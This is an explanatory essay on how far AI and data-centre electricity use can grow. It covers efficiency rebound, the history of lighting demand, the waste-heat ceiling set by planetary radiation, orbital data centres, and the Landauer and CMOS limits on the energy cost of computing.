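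Shehabi and colleagues calculated that American data centres would have needed nearly 170 TWh in 2020, rather than about 73, if operators had kept to the practices of 2010. Brookes's objection applies to this estimate of the savings too, because customers would have bought less computing at the higher cost.

### Savings that operators can make only once

Switching off an unused server saves electricity, but the operator cannot repeat that saving the next year. Studies from the early 2010s found that 10 to 30 per cent of American servers were running but doing no useful work. In Physics World's *Data centres risk spiralling energy costs*, Shehabi said that many of the efficiency gains came from correcting "some pretty egregious energy wasting practices", and that improvement slows down afterwards.

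Savings from better cooling also run out. Data Center Dynamics' *Don't look to the past for tomorrow's data center efficiencies* compares lowering a building's PUE from 2.5 to 1.2, which cuts its electricity use by 52 per cent, with lowering it from 1.2 to 1.1, which saves only 8 per cent. Gains from sharing servers are limited too. Shehabi and colleagues expected the average utilisation of ordinary American servers to double from 14 per cent in 2010 to 28 per cent in 2020. It could double once more, but a third doubling would take it past 100 per cent. Engineers can, however, keep improving chips and software for as long as physics allows.

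Masanet's team thought known improvements could absorb one more doubling of computing after 2018, but Berkeley Lab's *Data Centers Successful in Energy Efficiency Measures* warned that these improvements might last only a few years. American data centres' electricity use was already rising. The *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Shehabi, Smith and colleagues, 2024) dates the change to 2017, when servers with AI chips became numerous enough to affect the total.

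*Plateau That Never Comes* (Gujral, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026) makes the broader objection that people who predict a plateau tend to measure one part of the system, such as energy per query or PUE, and then draw conclusions about the whole. Efficiency savings may go into adding AI to more products, the kind of rebound that Luccioni and colleagues describe. The criticism is fair to make of many corporate sustainability reports, which describe efficiency gains next to rising consumption. It applies less to Masanet's team, who estimated total electricity use. Even where the criticism is right, it removes a reason to expect a plateau but gives no reason to think one won't come.

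### Lighting

Efficiency kept data centres' electricity use flat while demand for computing grew. For saturation, the example with the longest record is artificial light. In *Seven Centuries of Energy Services*, Fouquet and Pearson (2006) traced its price and use in the United Kingdom from 1300 to 2000. Between 1800 and 2000, as gas lamps and then electric bulbs replaced candles, the price of light fell to less than one three-thousandth of its 1800 level, and use per person rose 6,500-fold. Visualizing Energy's *Long run consumption and price of energy services in the United Kingdom*, which draws on Fouquet's later work, gives a rise of nearly 2,000-fold by 2010. Both figures show that the British kept buying more light for two centuries.

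Incomes also rose, which makes the record hard to interpret. If the lower price caused the whole 6,500-fold rise, the price elasticity of demand for light was about 1.1. But average income grew 15-fold over the same period. If that growth led people to buy 15 times as much light, the price elasticity was only about 0.76. More efficient lamps raised the energy used for lighting if the elasticity was above 1, and lowered it if the elasticity was below 1.

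In 2010, when light-emitting diodes (LEDs) were about to replace ordinary bulbs, Jeffrey Tsao and colleagues looked at data from several continents and three centuries. They found that societies had tended to spend about 0.7 per cent of their income on light, whether it was expensive or cheap, and saw no clear sign that demand was levelling off. This implies a price elasticity of demand of about one, at which more efficient lamps save no energy.

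This pattern ended in rich countries. An LED gives as much light as an old incandescent bulb for about a sixth of the electricity, so a household that replaced all its bulbs would have had to use six times as much light to keep its energy use the same, and few people want that much. Surveys by the US Department of Energy estimated that lighting used about 700 TWh of electricity in 2010 and 640 TWh in 2015, a fall that came while the population was growing and LEDs were still spreading. Regulations against inefficient bulbs sped up the change, but people were still free to install more lamps.

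Both sides can cite this history. For two centuries, predictions of saturation would have been wrong, but then electricity use fell within a few years. Fouquet and Pearson had warned against relying on past trends for long-run forecasts, because of both rebound and saturation.

In response to the argument from lighting, Huber and Mills agreed that bulbs and refrigerators were improving faster than people's demand for light and ice. But they argued in *Got a Computer?* that industrial history "teaches that something new, and with a plug at its tail end", always arrives, so people can have enough of every existing product and still want the next one. They pointed out that US electricity consumption had risen by more than 60 per cent in the two decades after the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American campaign group, predicted only minor increases.

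### Cars, appliances and energy use per person

Studies of cars and household appliances support the view that efficiency usually saves energy. Kenneth Gillingham, David Rapson and Gernot Wagner reviewed them in *The Rebound Effect and Energy Efficiency Policy* (2016) and found that most of the better estimates of direct rebound, the share of expected savings lost to extra use of the improved product, lay between about 5 and 40 per cent. A car that uses half as much fuel makes each trip cheaper, but the trip still takes as long, which limits how much more people drive. A more efficient refrigerator runs all day, just as the old one did.

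The three economists also separated efficiency gains that cost nothing from those that governments require. If a rule makes cars more efficient but also more expensive, the higher price discourages some buyers and offsets part of the rebound. The economists found little support for backfire, but they considered the effects of efficiency on innovation and productivity poorly understood. These effects matter most for a technology like AI. Estimates of rebound across whole economies, which try to include them, are higher.

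National energy figures are consistent with the household studies. According to the US Energy Information Administration, the average American used about a fifth less energy in 2023 than at the peak in the late 1970s. Electricity use per person kept growing for longer but has also levelled off. Berkeley Lab's figures for data centres' share of electricity use imply that the country used about 3,800 TWh in 2006 and 4,000 TWh in 2023, a rise of 5 per cent while the population grew by about 12 per cent.

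Economists and engineers disagree about why energy demand levels off. If Americans already have most of the heat, travel and appliances they want, efficiency gains will lower energy use, as they did with lighting. Huber and Mills conceded something similar in 1999, writing that Americans had "about as many motors and bulbs as we need".

Another explanation is that industry moved abroad. When a Chinese factory makes a washing machine for a customer in Ohio, the energy counts as China's. The Global Carbon Project's estimates of the carbon dioxide in traded goods suggest that this accounts for part of the American decline, because emissions from what Americans consume are roughly a tenth higher than from what they produce. For the world as a whole, where trade cancels out, energy use per person has continued to rise.

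In *Where Is My Flying Car?*, the engineer J. Storrs Hall argues that regulation and opposition to nuclear power ended a long period of growth in energy use in the 1970s, and that people would have found uses for far more energy had it been cheap. Fuel prices fell sharply in the mid-1980s, and Americans used more energy per person over the next fifteen years, but they never got back to the earlier peak. Price clearly mattered, but cheaper fuel alone didn't restore the old growth. This doesn't rule out Hall's explanation, because cheap oil is a poor substitute for the abundant nuclear electricity he had in mind.

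### Lovins and the IEA on AI

Amory Lovins, a physicist who has argued for energy efficiency since the 1970s, was among Huber and Mills's first critics. He told them in 1999 that efficiency was becoming more likely to outpace usage. In *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity* (2025), he says that companies built hundreds of unneeded power plants after the 1999 forecasts, and warns that the United States could repeat the mistake with AI and waste hundreds of billions of dollars. Cheap gas and newly opened electricity markets also encouraged that earlier construction, so the forecasts were only partly to blame.

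Lovins mainly argues that forecasts of AI's electricity use are uncertain. They multiply the future amount of AI services by the energy each service will need, and both depend on further quantities that nobody knows. He puts the improvement in AI's technical efficiency at about fourfold a year. A small error in such a rate compounds into a very large one by 2035.

Lovins also thinks many forecasters mistake connection requests for demand. By February 2025, the Texas grid operator had received requests to connect 99 GW of new load, more than twice the figure of a year earlier and more than the state's record peak demand of 85.5 GW. In northern Virginia, data centres had contracts for 40 GW, about eight times what they were using. Developers in both places had subsidies to pursue and little to lose by asking for too much. He wants regulators to make developers guarantee their payments for power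 with bonds or insurance. The price of that insurance would indicate how likely a project was to fail.

His evidence on actual consumption has aged less well. He wrote that American demand from AI had "scarcely yet emerged from the noise", but that was before the 50 per cent jump in consumption at the world's AI-focused data centres in 2025. The expectation he cited for global demand, that data centres would account for 5 to 10 per cent of the growth in world electricity use to 2030, has held up better. In 2025 they accounted for about a twelfth of that year's growth.

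AI could also raise energy use outside data centres by making economies grow faster. The IEA modelled this with the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, by estimating task by task how much AI might raise productivity. It found that AI-driven growth would make world energy demand 1 to 4 per cent higher in 2035 than it would otherwise be. The effect is small because most of the growth would occur in knowledge-intensive services and rich countries, where extra output needs relatively little energy.

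One to 4 per cent of the world's energy is still a lot compared with what data centres use. Elsewhere in the report, the IEA says that 13 exajoules is about 3 per cent of final energy consumption, so 1 per cent is about 1,200 TWh. That is more than the 950 TWh of electricity it expects all data centres to use in 2030. But it also estimates that known uses of AI, in industry for example, could save 13 exajoules by 2035 if companies adopted them widely, so the two effects could roughly cancel out. However, a model that adds up productivity gains on existing tasks is of little use for predicting the effects of AI that invents new industries or runs factories full of robots, which are the cases in which energy use would grow most.

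### Can people have enough of AI agents?

Demand for lighting levelled off because light in a home or office is useful only if someone sees it. The number of people, their waking hours and the brightness they find comfortable limit how much light they can use. Demand for chatbot text written for a single reader has the same kind of limit.

Agents are more like the lamps used to grow plants indoors. Lovins estimates that indoor cannabis cultivation takes about 1 per cent of US electricity, much of it for lighting. Human eyesight doesn't limit that demand, because the light is for the plants. A grower stops adding lamps when the extra crop would sell for less than it costs to produce, and if electricity were free, the limit would be how much cannabis people wanted to buy. Demand for agents' computing likewise depends on the market for their results, so it can level off in software while still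 growing in drug research.

What customers pay shows little sign of saturation so far. The IEA reports that over about a year, the major AI companies' active users tripled and their revenue rose to five times its earlier level, so revenue per user rose by about two-thirds. Part of that increase may come from businesses joining individual subscribers, or from free users starting to pay. But people who have had enough of something spend less on it as its price falls, as households with LEDs now do on light.

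## The case that physics caps total energy use

Even if demand for AI has no limit, the electricity it uses on Earth cannot grow forever. The planet can lose the heat from computers only by radiating it into space. If people release enough heat, the Earth must get hotter to radiate the extra away. The waste-heat ceiling is the energy use at which that warming becomes unacceptable.

### How a planet loses heat

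Any machine that converts energy into useful work loses some of it as heat. The physicists Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, write the loss as

Q = (1 − η)E

where E is the energy supplied, η is the machine's efficiency and Q is the heat. A power station with an efficiency of 35 per cent loses 65 per cent of its fuel's energy on the spot. The rest reaches a data centre as electricity, and the chips turn that into heat as well. Other work ends the same way. A lorry's motion warms its brakes and the air, and the light from a lamp warms the walls. A little energy escapes as light and radio waves that reach space, but Balbi and Lingam think it reasonable to count everything people use as heat.

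The Stefan-Boltzmann law gives the rate at which a surface radiates heat:

P = εσAT⁴

Here P is the power radiated, A is the surface's area and T is its temperature in kelvin above absolute zero. The constant σ is 5.67 × 10^-8 watts per square metre per kelvin to the fourth power. The emissivity, ε, is the fraction, from 0 to 1, of the power that a perfect radiator would emit at the same temperature. Because of the fourth power, a surface that becomes 1 per cent hotter radiates about 4 per cent more. A planet that receives extra heat therefore warms only until it radiates as much as it takes in.

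The Earth receives about 173,000 terawatts (TW, or trillions of watts) of sunlight. Clouds, ice and bare ground reflect about 30 per cent, and the Earth absorbs the other 122,000 TW, or 239 watts per square metre of its surface. A perfect radiator would have to be at 255 K, or −18°C, to give off that much. Greenhouse gases keep the surface about 33 degrees warmer.

People use energy of all kinds at a rate of about 20 TW. Spread over the globe, that comes to 0.04 watts per square metre, while the greenhouse gases people have added trap 2.7 watts over the same area. Waste heat already warms some dense cities, but it has almost no effect on the planet's average temperature.

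### Murphy's arithmetic

The Soviet climatologist Mikhail Budyko warned in 1969 that, at the growth rates of the time, heat from human activity would rival heat from the Sun within two hundred years. Tom Murphy, a physicist at the University of California, San Diego, brought the argument to a wider audience in *Galactic-Scale Energy*, a 2011 post on his blog, Do the Math. He made the case again in *Limits to economic growth*, published in *Nature Physics* in 2022.

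American energy use had grown by 2.9 per cent a year since 1650. Murphy chose a lower rate, 2.3 per cent, which is close to the world's growth over the past century and makes the sums easy because it gives a tenfold rise every hundred years. Starting from 20 TW, the world would use 200 TW after one century, 2,000 after two and 20,000 after three. It would use as much energy as the Earth absorbs from the Sun after

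100 × log₁₀(122,000 ÷ 20) ≈ 380 years

Murphy himself started from 12 TW in 2011 and 18 TW in 2022, and got about 400 years both times. (He compared energy use with absorbed sunlight in the first case and with all incoming sunlight in the second.)

Murphy also considered which energy sources could keep up with this growth. Solar panels with an efficiency of 20 per cent would supply about 7,000 TW if they covered all the land on Earth, and energy use growing at 2.3 per cent a year would exceed that in about 250 years. Perfectly efficient panels covering land and sea would meet demand until year 380. Wind, rivers and plants also get their energy from the Sun, so they add nothing to the total. Nuclear fission or fusion could in principle supply more, but by then the heat would be unbearable. If human energy use matched absorbed sunlight, the Earth would have to radiate twice as much energy as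 it does now, and its average temperature would rise from 15°C to nearly 70°C. Murphy calculates that continued growth would bring the surface to the boiling point of water in just over 400 years.

In Do the Math's *Exponential Economist Meets Finite Physicist*, Murphy recounts a dinner conversation with an economist who asked whether engineers could pipe or beam the heat away instead. Murphy answers that people can beam light and radio waves into space, but these are high-grade forms of energy. Waste heat is low-grade, and engineers can turn only a small part of it back into a form they could beam.

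Murphy doesn't expect any of this to happen. He offers the calculation "merely as an illustration of the absurdity of blind extrapolation", and thinks energy use is more likely to peak within decades. Growth in energy use has already slowed over the past fifty years. The date is very sensitive to the growth rate, as the gap between Budyko's estimate of two centuries and Murphy's of four suggests. The conclusion that growth must stop at some point depends much less on the rate, because any steady percentage growth eventually passes any fixed limit.

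### How hot, and how soon

Balbi and Lingam wanted to know how long any technological civilisation could keep increasing its energy use on a planet like the Earth. They calculate the warming from the same balance between heat gained and heat radiated:

ΔT = T × [(1 + Q ÷ F)^¼ − 1]

In this formula, T is the present average temperature of 288 K, Q is the waste heat per square metre and F is the absorbed sunlight per square metre. They consider two danger points. A rapid rise of about 6°C might be enough to collapse the world's ecosystems, judging by simulations in which some extinctions cause others. A rise of about 42°C would make the upper atmosphere so moist that the planet could lose much of its water to space.

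The table applies their formula to the whole world, starting from 20 TW, and, for comparison, to data centres alone, starting from an average draw of 55 GW in 2025.

| Heat released | Share of absorbed sunlight | Warming | Years for the world at 1% a year | Years for the world at 2.3% a year | Years for data centres, doubling every five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,220 TW | 1% | 0.7°C | 410 | 180 | 72 |
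| 10,500 TW | 9% | 6°C | 630 | 270 | 88 |
| 88,000 TW | 72% | 42°C | 840 | 360 | 103 |
| 122,000 TW | 100% | 54°C | 880 | 380 | 105 |

Balbi and Lingam estimate that a civilisation whose energy use grows by about 1 per cent a year makes its planet uninhabitable within roughly 1,000 years of the start of its industrial growth. For humans, that start was around 1800.

The formula probably understates the warming, because it leaves out changes that the heat would cause, such as more water vapour in the air. Balbi and Lingam applied it to another researcher's projection of waste heat in the United States and western Europe in 2100 and got 0.36°C, while detailed climate simulations had given 0.44 to 0.54°C. An error of that size hardly changes the dates. Even if people released only a tenth as much heat for the same energy, growth in energy use of 2.3 per cent a year would bring the heat back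 to its original level in a century.

Solar power changes the calculation more, because the Earth would have absorbed most of the sunlight that falls on a panel anyway, while fuel releases heat that would otherwise have stayed in the ground. A solar panel adds heat only by absorbing light that the brighter ground beneath it would have reflected. For perfect panels on ground of average brightness, Balbi and Lingam estimate that this added heat equals 30 per cent of the energy supplied.

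Real panels do worse. Suppose a panel absorbs 95 per cent of the light, turns 20 per cent into electricity and stands on ground that used to absorb 70 per cent. The Earth then gains 1.25 units of heat for every unit of electricity, compared with 2.9 units from a fuel-burning or nuclear station that is 35 per cent efficient. On darker ground, the panel could add less than half a unit. A world that ran on sunlight could therefore use more electricity before it overheated, but never more than the sunlight it collected.

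### Data centres on the same curve

The 55 GW that data centres draw is less than 0.3 per cent of the energy people use. But their use is growing much faster than 2.3 per cent a year, and the IEA's projection of 950 TWh for 2030 implies that it will double in just over five years. If it went on doubling every five years, data centres would need 20 TW, as much as people now use for everything, in about 42 years. They would reach 1 per cent of absorbed sunlight after

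5 × log₂(1,220 ÷ 0.055) ≈ 72 years

These dates are illustrations, not forecasts. No industry has sustained such growth for anywhere near that long, and customers would have to pay for it. At the costs assumed earlier for a tenfold rise in electricity use, computing that drew 20 TW would cost about $120 trillion a year, more than the world economy now produces. The cost of computing per unit of electricity would have to fall sharply, or the world would have to become far richer, before data centres reached even 20 TW.

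The dates depend heavily on the assumed growth rate. If electricity use by all data centres grew by 50 per cent a year, as it did in 2025 for those specialising in AI, it would reach 1,220 TW in about 25 years. Supplying that much power would take the equivalent of 1.2 million large nuclear reactors. *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* calls the thermal bottleneck "impending", but for the planet as a whole, that description would be justified only if growth continued at close to this rate.

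### Growing richer on the same energy

Economists usually reply that economies can grow without using more energy. The professor in Murphy's account accepted that energy use might have to level off, but argued that people would keep using energy more efficiently and finding new uses for it. The economist Noah Smith, criticising the essay in Noahpinion (2012), complained that Murphy had made the professor "a mild, bumbling individual", so the dialogue may not give economics its best defence. Still, the professor's point is a serious one, because the energy needed for each dollar of world output has been falling by about 1 per cent a year, according to Murphy's 2022 article.

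Murphy gives two answers. In his second 2011 essay, which the website Resilience republished as *Galactic scale energy Part 2*, he argues that efficiency gains will run out. Electric motors already convert most of their energy into motion, and the best LEDs were within a factor of three of the theoretical limit. Heat engines, which include power stations and car engines, account for about two-thirds of energy use, and he doubts that engineers can even double their efficiency. He expects the efficiency of society as a whole to double, or perhaps triple or quadruple. He notes that new computer designs can do the same job with far less energy, but the Landauer limit sets a minimum on the energy computers need.

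Murphy's other answer concerns prices. Suppose energy use stops growing when half of all spending goes on physical goods such as food, fuel and materials. If the economy still grows by 2.3 per cent a year, all the growth has to come from things like counselling, art and software. After a century physical goods make up 5 per cent of spending, and after two centuries 0.5 per cent. He finds it absurd that essential goods whose supply cannot grow would become almost free, because one rich person could buy them all and raise the price.

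This argument is less convincing than Murphy's physics. A product's share of spending can shrink without its price falling. If incomes rise tenfold and the price of bread stays the same, bread takes a tenth of its old share of income, but the baker earns as much per loaf as before. Murphy's argument about farmers is better. They would fall far behind everybody else unless food prices rose along with other people's incomes. Those rising prices would keep food's share of spending from shrinking indefinitely, but the argument would be much weaker if machines did the farming.

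Murphy and the professor disagree about whether income can keep growing after energy use stops growing, but both accept that energy use could stop growing. Their disagreement therefore matters little for the question of electricity. An AI industry with a fixed supply of electricity could still earn more every year by doing more valuable work with it.

Blocking some sunlight would also raise the ceiling on energy use. Balbi and Lingam mention doing this with reflective particles in the atmosphere or giant sunshades in space. Blocking 1 per cent of the sunlight that the Earth absorbs would offset another 1,220 TW of heat from human energy use. Blocking all of it would kill every plant and still offset only 122,000 TW. At 2.3 per cent annual growth, energy use would double from that level in thirty years.

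### Data centres in orbit

Several companies now propose moving computing into space. A satellite in a "sun-synchronous" orbit can follow the line between day and night, where its solar panels are almost never in shade and it needs no heavy batteries. Each square metre facing the Sun receives about 1,360 watts. If the panels convert a quarter of that to electricity, a 1 GW data centre would need about 2.9 square kilometres of panels.

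Cooling is harder in space than on the ground. A vacuum has no air or water to carry heat away, so a satellite has to radiate its heat, just as the Earth does. By the Stefan-Boltzmann law, a flat plate at 300 K (27°C) with an emissivity of 0.9, radiating from both sides, gives off about 830 watts per square metre. Losing 1 GW would take about 1.2 square kilometres of plate, or more if sunlight or warmth from the Earth fell on it. At 350 K (77°C), 0.65 square kilometres would be enough, but the chips would have to run hotter than the plate.

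The radiators would therefore be smaller than the solar panels, and physics doesn't rule them out. They are heavy, though, because they need pipes to carry heat from the chips, and every kilogram costs money to launch.

Google put a first satellite for its Project Suncatcher into orbit on 1 October 2026. It is about the size of a refrigerator and carries four of the company's AI chips. NPR's *Google launches Project Suncatcher, a step towards AI data centers in space* (2026) reports that the chips will run for only 15 minutes at a time because of the heat. Google wants to keep the satellite working for a year and to launch two more in 2027 to test the laser link between them. The company had already tested the chips on the ground with a proton beam, and they survived nearly three times the radiation expected over five years, according to TechRepublic's *Google’s ‘Project Suncatcher’ Aims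 to Power AI Data Centers from Space*.

Google Research's *Exploring a space-based, scalable AI infrastructure system design* reports no fundamental physical obstacle to data centres in orbit, but lists cooling, fast links to the ground and reliability as unsolved. It also suggests that launch prices could fall below $200 per kilogram by the mid-2030s, which might bring the cost of running a data centre in orbit close to that of one on Earth. Travis Beals, who leads the project, told NPR that he doesn't expect computing in space to be cheaper within five years. Brandon Lucia, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, thinks upkeep could be ten or even a hundred times as costly and complex in orbit as on the ground.

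On 25 November 2026 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which assigns radio frequencies to American satellites, authorised SpaceX to launch up to a million computing satellites under the name Starmind. Each would be 70 to 75 metres across (Szondy, 2026, *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation*).

The FCC's deadlines are loose at first: one satellite by November 2033, a tenth of the satellites by 2035, half by 2038 and the rest by 2040 (Marcia Smith, 2026, *FCC Approves Elon Musk's One Million Orbital Data Centers*). SpaceX has told investors it could start in 2028, and *SpaceX Just Revealed That Orbital Data Centers Will Be Here Sooner* (Griessel, 2026) reports that the company may start in 2027. Astronomers object to the effect on the night sky, and others worry about collisions and about pollution from satellites burning up.

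The authorisation allows SpaceX to try, but it is not evidence that the business would be profitable. For now the company is also building on the ground. In October its chief executive, Elon Musk, said it could add about 10 GW of computing on land in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Musk Says SpaceX Could Add About 10 Gigawatts of Ground AI Capacity* (2026).

### A higher ceiling

Suppose SpaceX launched all million satellites and each supplied its chips with 100 kilowatts, a round number for illustration. Together they would provide 100 gigawatts, nearly twice the average draw of all data centres in 2025. If data centres' demand doubled every five years from its 2025 level, it would grow by 100 gigawatts in seven and a half years.

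Satellites in low orbit would also send some of their heat to Earth. Starmind's would fly at 500 to 1,002 kilometres, where the Earth fills between a quarter and a third of the sky. If a satellite radiated equally in all directions, that share of its heat would reach the planet, although its operator could reduce the share by angling the radiators. Without such angling, moving every data centre to these orbits would raise the ceiling three- or fourfold, and energy use that doubled every five years would reach the new ceiling eight to ten years after the old one.

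Satellites orbiting the Sun far from the Earth would avoid this problem, and Balbi and Lingam agree that a civilisation could get round their limit "to some degree" by spreading its machines through space. The next ceiling is the output of the Sun. In his first essay, also available from Resilience as *Galactic-scale energy* (2011), Murphy calculates that energy use growing at 2.3 per cent a year would reach that ceiling in about 1,350 years, and the combined output of all the stars in the Milky Way about 1,100 years later. Light takes about 100,000 years to cross the galaxy, so nobody could collect that energy in time. Data centres that doubled their energy use every five years would need all the Sun's power in about 260 years.

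The claim that AI's energy use will always grow is therefore false if taken literally, but the physical limit is far above projected use. The 950 TWh that the IEA projects for 2030 is an average of about 108 GW, roughly one eleven-thousandth of the 1,220 TW at which waste heat would warm the planet by 0.7°C. Many things could stop data centres from buying every new power station for the next thirty years, including a shortage of transformers or of paying customers, but the planet's ability to shed heat is unlikely to be one of them.

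## How far the energy cost of computing can fall

An operator with a fixed supply of electricity can do more computing only if each operation takes less energy. From 1946 to 2000, the number of arithmetic operations that computers could do per joule (one watt for one second) doubled about every 1.5 years, according to Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu's *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (2023). Those 36 doublings multiplied efficiency nearly 70 billion times. Since 2000 each doubling has taken about 2.7 years, an improvement of 29 per cent a year. Each operation on today's chips still takes far more energy than the Landauer limit, the minimum for erasing one bit.

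### Landauer's limit

In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued that a computer must release heat whenever it erases information. A box containing a single gas molecule shows why. A partition divides the box in half, and the molecule stores one bit: 0 if it is on the left, 1 if it is on the right. To reset the bit to 0 without checking where the molecule is, an engineer removes the partition, so that the molecule can be anywhere in the box, and then pushes a piston in from the right until only the left half remains.

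The molecule keeps hitting the piston, so pushing takes work. The pressure of one molecule in a volume V is kT/V, where T is the temperature in kelvin and k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin. Adding up the work as the volume shrinks by half gives

W = kT ln 2

where ln 2 is about 0.693. The molecule's own energy depends only on its temperature, which the surroundings hold steady, so all of this work leaves the box as heat. At 300 K, or 27°C, it comes to 2.9 × 10^-21 joules.

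The same minimum applies to transistors and magnetic disks. Erasure turns two possible states into one, which lowers the entropy (roughly, the disorder) of the memory by k ln 2. Under the second law of thermodynamics, total entropy can't fall, so the surroundings must gain at least as much, which takes at least kT ln 2 of heat. Cooling the chip doesn't avoid this limit. A colder chip can erase a bit with less energy, but a refrigerator must then move the heat to a warmer room, and even a perfect refrigerator would use all the energy saved.

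### Why chips use far more

The H100, an AI chip that Nvidia introduced in 2022, draws 700 watts and does about 10^15 operations a second on 16-bit numbers. Each operation uses 7 × 10^-13 joules, enough to erase 240 million bits at the Landauer limit. Ho and colleagues collected estimates of how much energy the individual steps use in modern chips. In the table, a femtojoule (fJ) is 10^-15 joules.

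| Step | Energy | Multiple of the Landauer limit |
|---|---|---|
| Switching one logic gate | 0.1–100 fJ | 35,000 to 35 million |
| One 16-bit arithmetic operation | about 150 fJ | 50 million |
| Moving one bit across a chip | 600 fJ | 210 million |
| Moving one bit off the chip | 1,000–10,000 fJ | 350 million to 3.5 billion |
| Reading one bit from main memory | about 5,000 fJ | 1.7 billion |

Moving data takes more energy than calculating with it. Fetching a 16-bit number from memory takes about 80,000 femtojoules (fJ), over 500 times as much as the arithmetic. This matters especially for language models, because a chip has to read the model's parameters (the numbers it learned in training) again for every new token. If the chip answers a hundred users at once, it can read each parameter once and use it for all of them. Engineers call this batching, and it is one reason a busy data centre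 uses less energy per request than a quiet one.

Part of the gap exists because bits must be reliable. Heat makes electrons move randomly, and a bit protected by an energy barrier of only kT ln 2 would keep flipping by accident. The chance of a flip falls roughly as e^(−E/kT), where E is the height of the barrier. The H100 has 80 billion transistors and runs at 1.83 billion cycles a second. If a tenth of the transistors switch in each cycle, a chip with barriers of 60kT, or 87 times the Landauer limit, would make about one error every three months. Ho and colleagues likewise allow 10 to 100 times the limit for reliability.

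Each operation also requires many transistors to switch. A circuit that multiplies two 4-bit numbers contains about 300 transistors, of which perhaps 30 switch during each multiplication. A real processor needs more transistors for control, and Ho and colleagues estimate that the H100 has roughly ten times as many per operation as the arithmetic alone requires.

Then there are the wires. The energy needed to charge them is

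E = C × L × N × V²

where C is the capacitance per metre (the charge a wire holds for each volt), L is the average length of a wire, N is the number of wires charged per operation and V is the voltage. Transistors have become much smaller, but the capacitance of a given length of wire hardly changed between 2007 and 2022, and a modern chip contains kilometres of it. A study from 2004 found that wires took about half of the power used for switching, and their share has probably grown.

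In the formula, energy depends on the square of the voltage, so cutting the supply from 0.7 to 0.2 volts would save over nine-tenths of the energy. But transistors switch more slowly at lower voltages and leak current for longer while switching. Some engineers think a practical chip needs at least 0.5 volts, with 0.2 to keep leakage down and another 0.3 to push enough current through. Spacing the wires further apart would also save energy, but signals would have further to go, and even light travels only 16 centimetres in one cycle of the H100.

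### The room left in present technology

Ho and colleagues put a plausible range on each of these quantities and drew many random combinations of values. Their central estimate is that CMOS, the transistor technology used in nearly all of today's chips, can reach 4.7 × 10^15 operations per joule on 4-bit numbers. Multiplying 16-bit numbers takes roughly 16 times as much circuitry as multiplying 4-bit numbers, so this is equivalent to 2.9 × 10^14 16-bit operations per joule, about 207 times the H100's efficiency.

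The estimate of a 207-fold remaining gain has a standard deviation of a factor of five in either direction, so the gain could easily be 40-fold or 1,000-fold. At the recent pace of one doubling every 2.7 years, chips would achieve a 40-fold gain in about 14 years, a 207-fold gain in 21 and a 1,000-fold gain in 27. Counting from the H100's launch, efficiency would stop improving between the late 2030s and 2050. Each 4-bit operation would still use as much energy as 74,000 bit erasures at Landauer's limit.

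I would expect the real limit for AI to be lower than the central estimate suggests, but the report's evidence cannot settle it.

 

Ho and colleagues counted mainly the wires inside the arithmetic unit and left out the longer trips to memory, where AI chips spend much of their energy. But they also excluded several technologies that could raise the limit on efficiency, including chips that calculate inside their memory and chips that send signals as light.

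AI developers can also save energy by using less precise numbers. A chip doing 4-bit arithmetic at the central limit would perform about 3,300 times as many operations per joule as the H100 does with 16-bit arithmetic. But developers can make the switch from 16 bits to 4 only once, and a model gives worse answers if its numbers are too coarse.

The limit also sets a minimum price for computing. In 2023 an H100 cost about $30,000, and the electricity to run it for five years cost about $3,000. Even if chips were free, a dollar of electricity at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour would buy about 5 × 10^19 operations on an H100, and about 10^22 at the central estimate of the limit.

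### Reversible computing

Landauer's limit applies to erasing information, and a computer doesn't strictly have to erase any. An ordinary AND gate outputs 1 only if both of its inputs are 1. When it outputs 0, it loses the information about which of the three other combinations went in. A reversible gate keeps enough information in its output to recover the input. In 1973 Charles Bennett, also at IBM, showed that any program could work this way. The program keeps its intermediate results, copies out the answer and then runs backwards to clear them, which takes about twice as many steps and a lot of extra memory.

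The hardware has to recover energy too. Today's chips charge a wire by connecting it abruptly to the power supply, and later they let the charge drain away as heat. If the voltage rises gradually instead, the loss is about

energy lost = (RC ÷ t) × CV²

where R is the resistance, C is now the capacitance of the whole wire and t is the time taken. Abrupt charging loses half of CV². Taking 20 times RC loses a twentieth of CV², a tenth as much, and taking ten times longer again cuts the loss by another factor of ten. With perfect components there would be no minimum, but a computer that used almost no energy would also be almost infinitely slow.

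Slow chips are expensive when the chip costs more than its electricity. Suppose a reversible H100 ran ten times slower and used a tenth of the energy per operation. Matching one ordinary H100 would take ten of them, so a buyer would spend $270,000 more on chips to save $2,700 on electricity over five years. The trade would look better if chips became very cheap. Each slow chip would also give off a hundredth as much heat as an ordinary H100, which would let manufacturers stack many layers of circuits without overheating them.

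Ho and colleagues left reversible designs out of their estimate because chipmakers would have to substantially redesign their circuits so that signals arrive in step. Start-ups such as Vaire Computing have worked on prototypes, but the AI industry still runs on irreversible chips. Reversible computing is a reason not to treat the 207-fold estimate as a law of physics, though it's too early to expect the technology to make AI cheaper.

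### The brain's 20 watts

The human brain runs on about 20 watts, a thirty-fifth of what an H100 draws. People often cite this as proof that computers could be far more efficient. Nobody knows how much computing the brain does, so the comparison can't show how much more efficient they could be.

Zhirnov (2021), in *Decadal Plan for Semiconductors*, uses an estimate that the brain performs 10^14 instructions a second, which the roboticist Hans Moravec derived in 1998 from how the brain processes images. This gives the brain an efficiency of 5 × 10^12 instructions per joule, about 3.5 times the H100's efficiency in 16-bit operations. Joseph Carlsmith's 2020 review for the funder Open Philanthropy gave a range of roughly 10^13 to 10^17 operations a second for reproducing what the brain's cells do. At the low end, the H100 is already nearly three times as efficient as the brain, while at the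 high end the brain is about 3,600 times as efficient as the H100 and well beyond the central limit for CMOS.

The comparison with brains is more useful for whole abilities than for individual operations. Brains learn languages, drive cars and prove theorems on 20 watts, so physics clearly allows a machine to do the same. But brains run slowly, with cells that fire at most a few hundred times a second, and they keep memory and calculation in the same place. Chip designers could more easily copy the brain's combination of memory and calculation than its slowness, for the same reason that slow reversible chips are uneconomical.

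### Chips, software and model design

The IEA found that energy per AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year. Better chips can't explain most of this drop, because if chips improve by 29 per cent a year, software and model design must account for the remaining factor of nearly eight.

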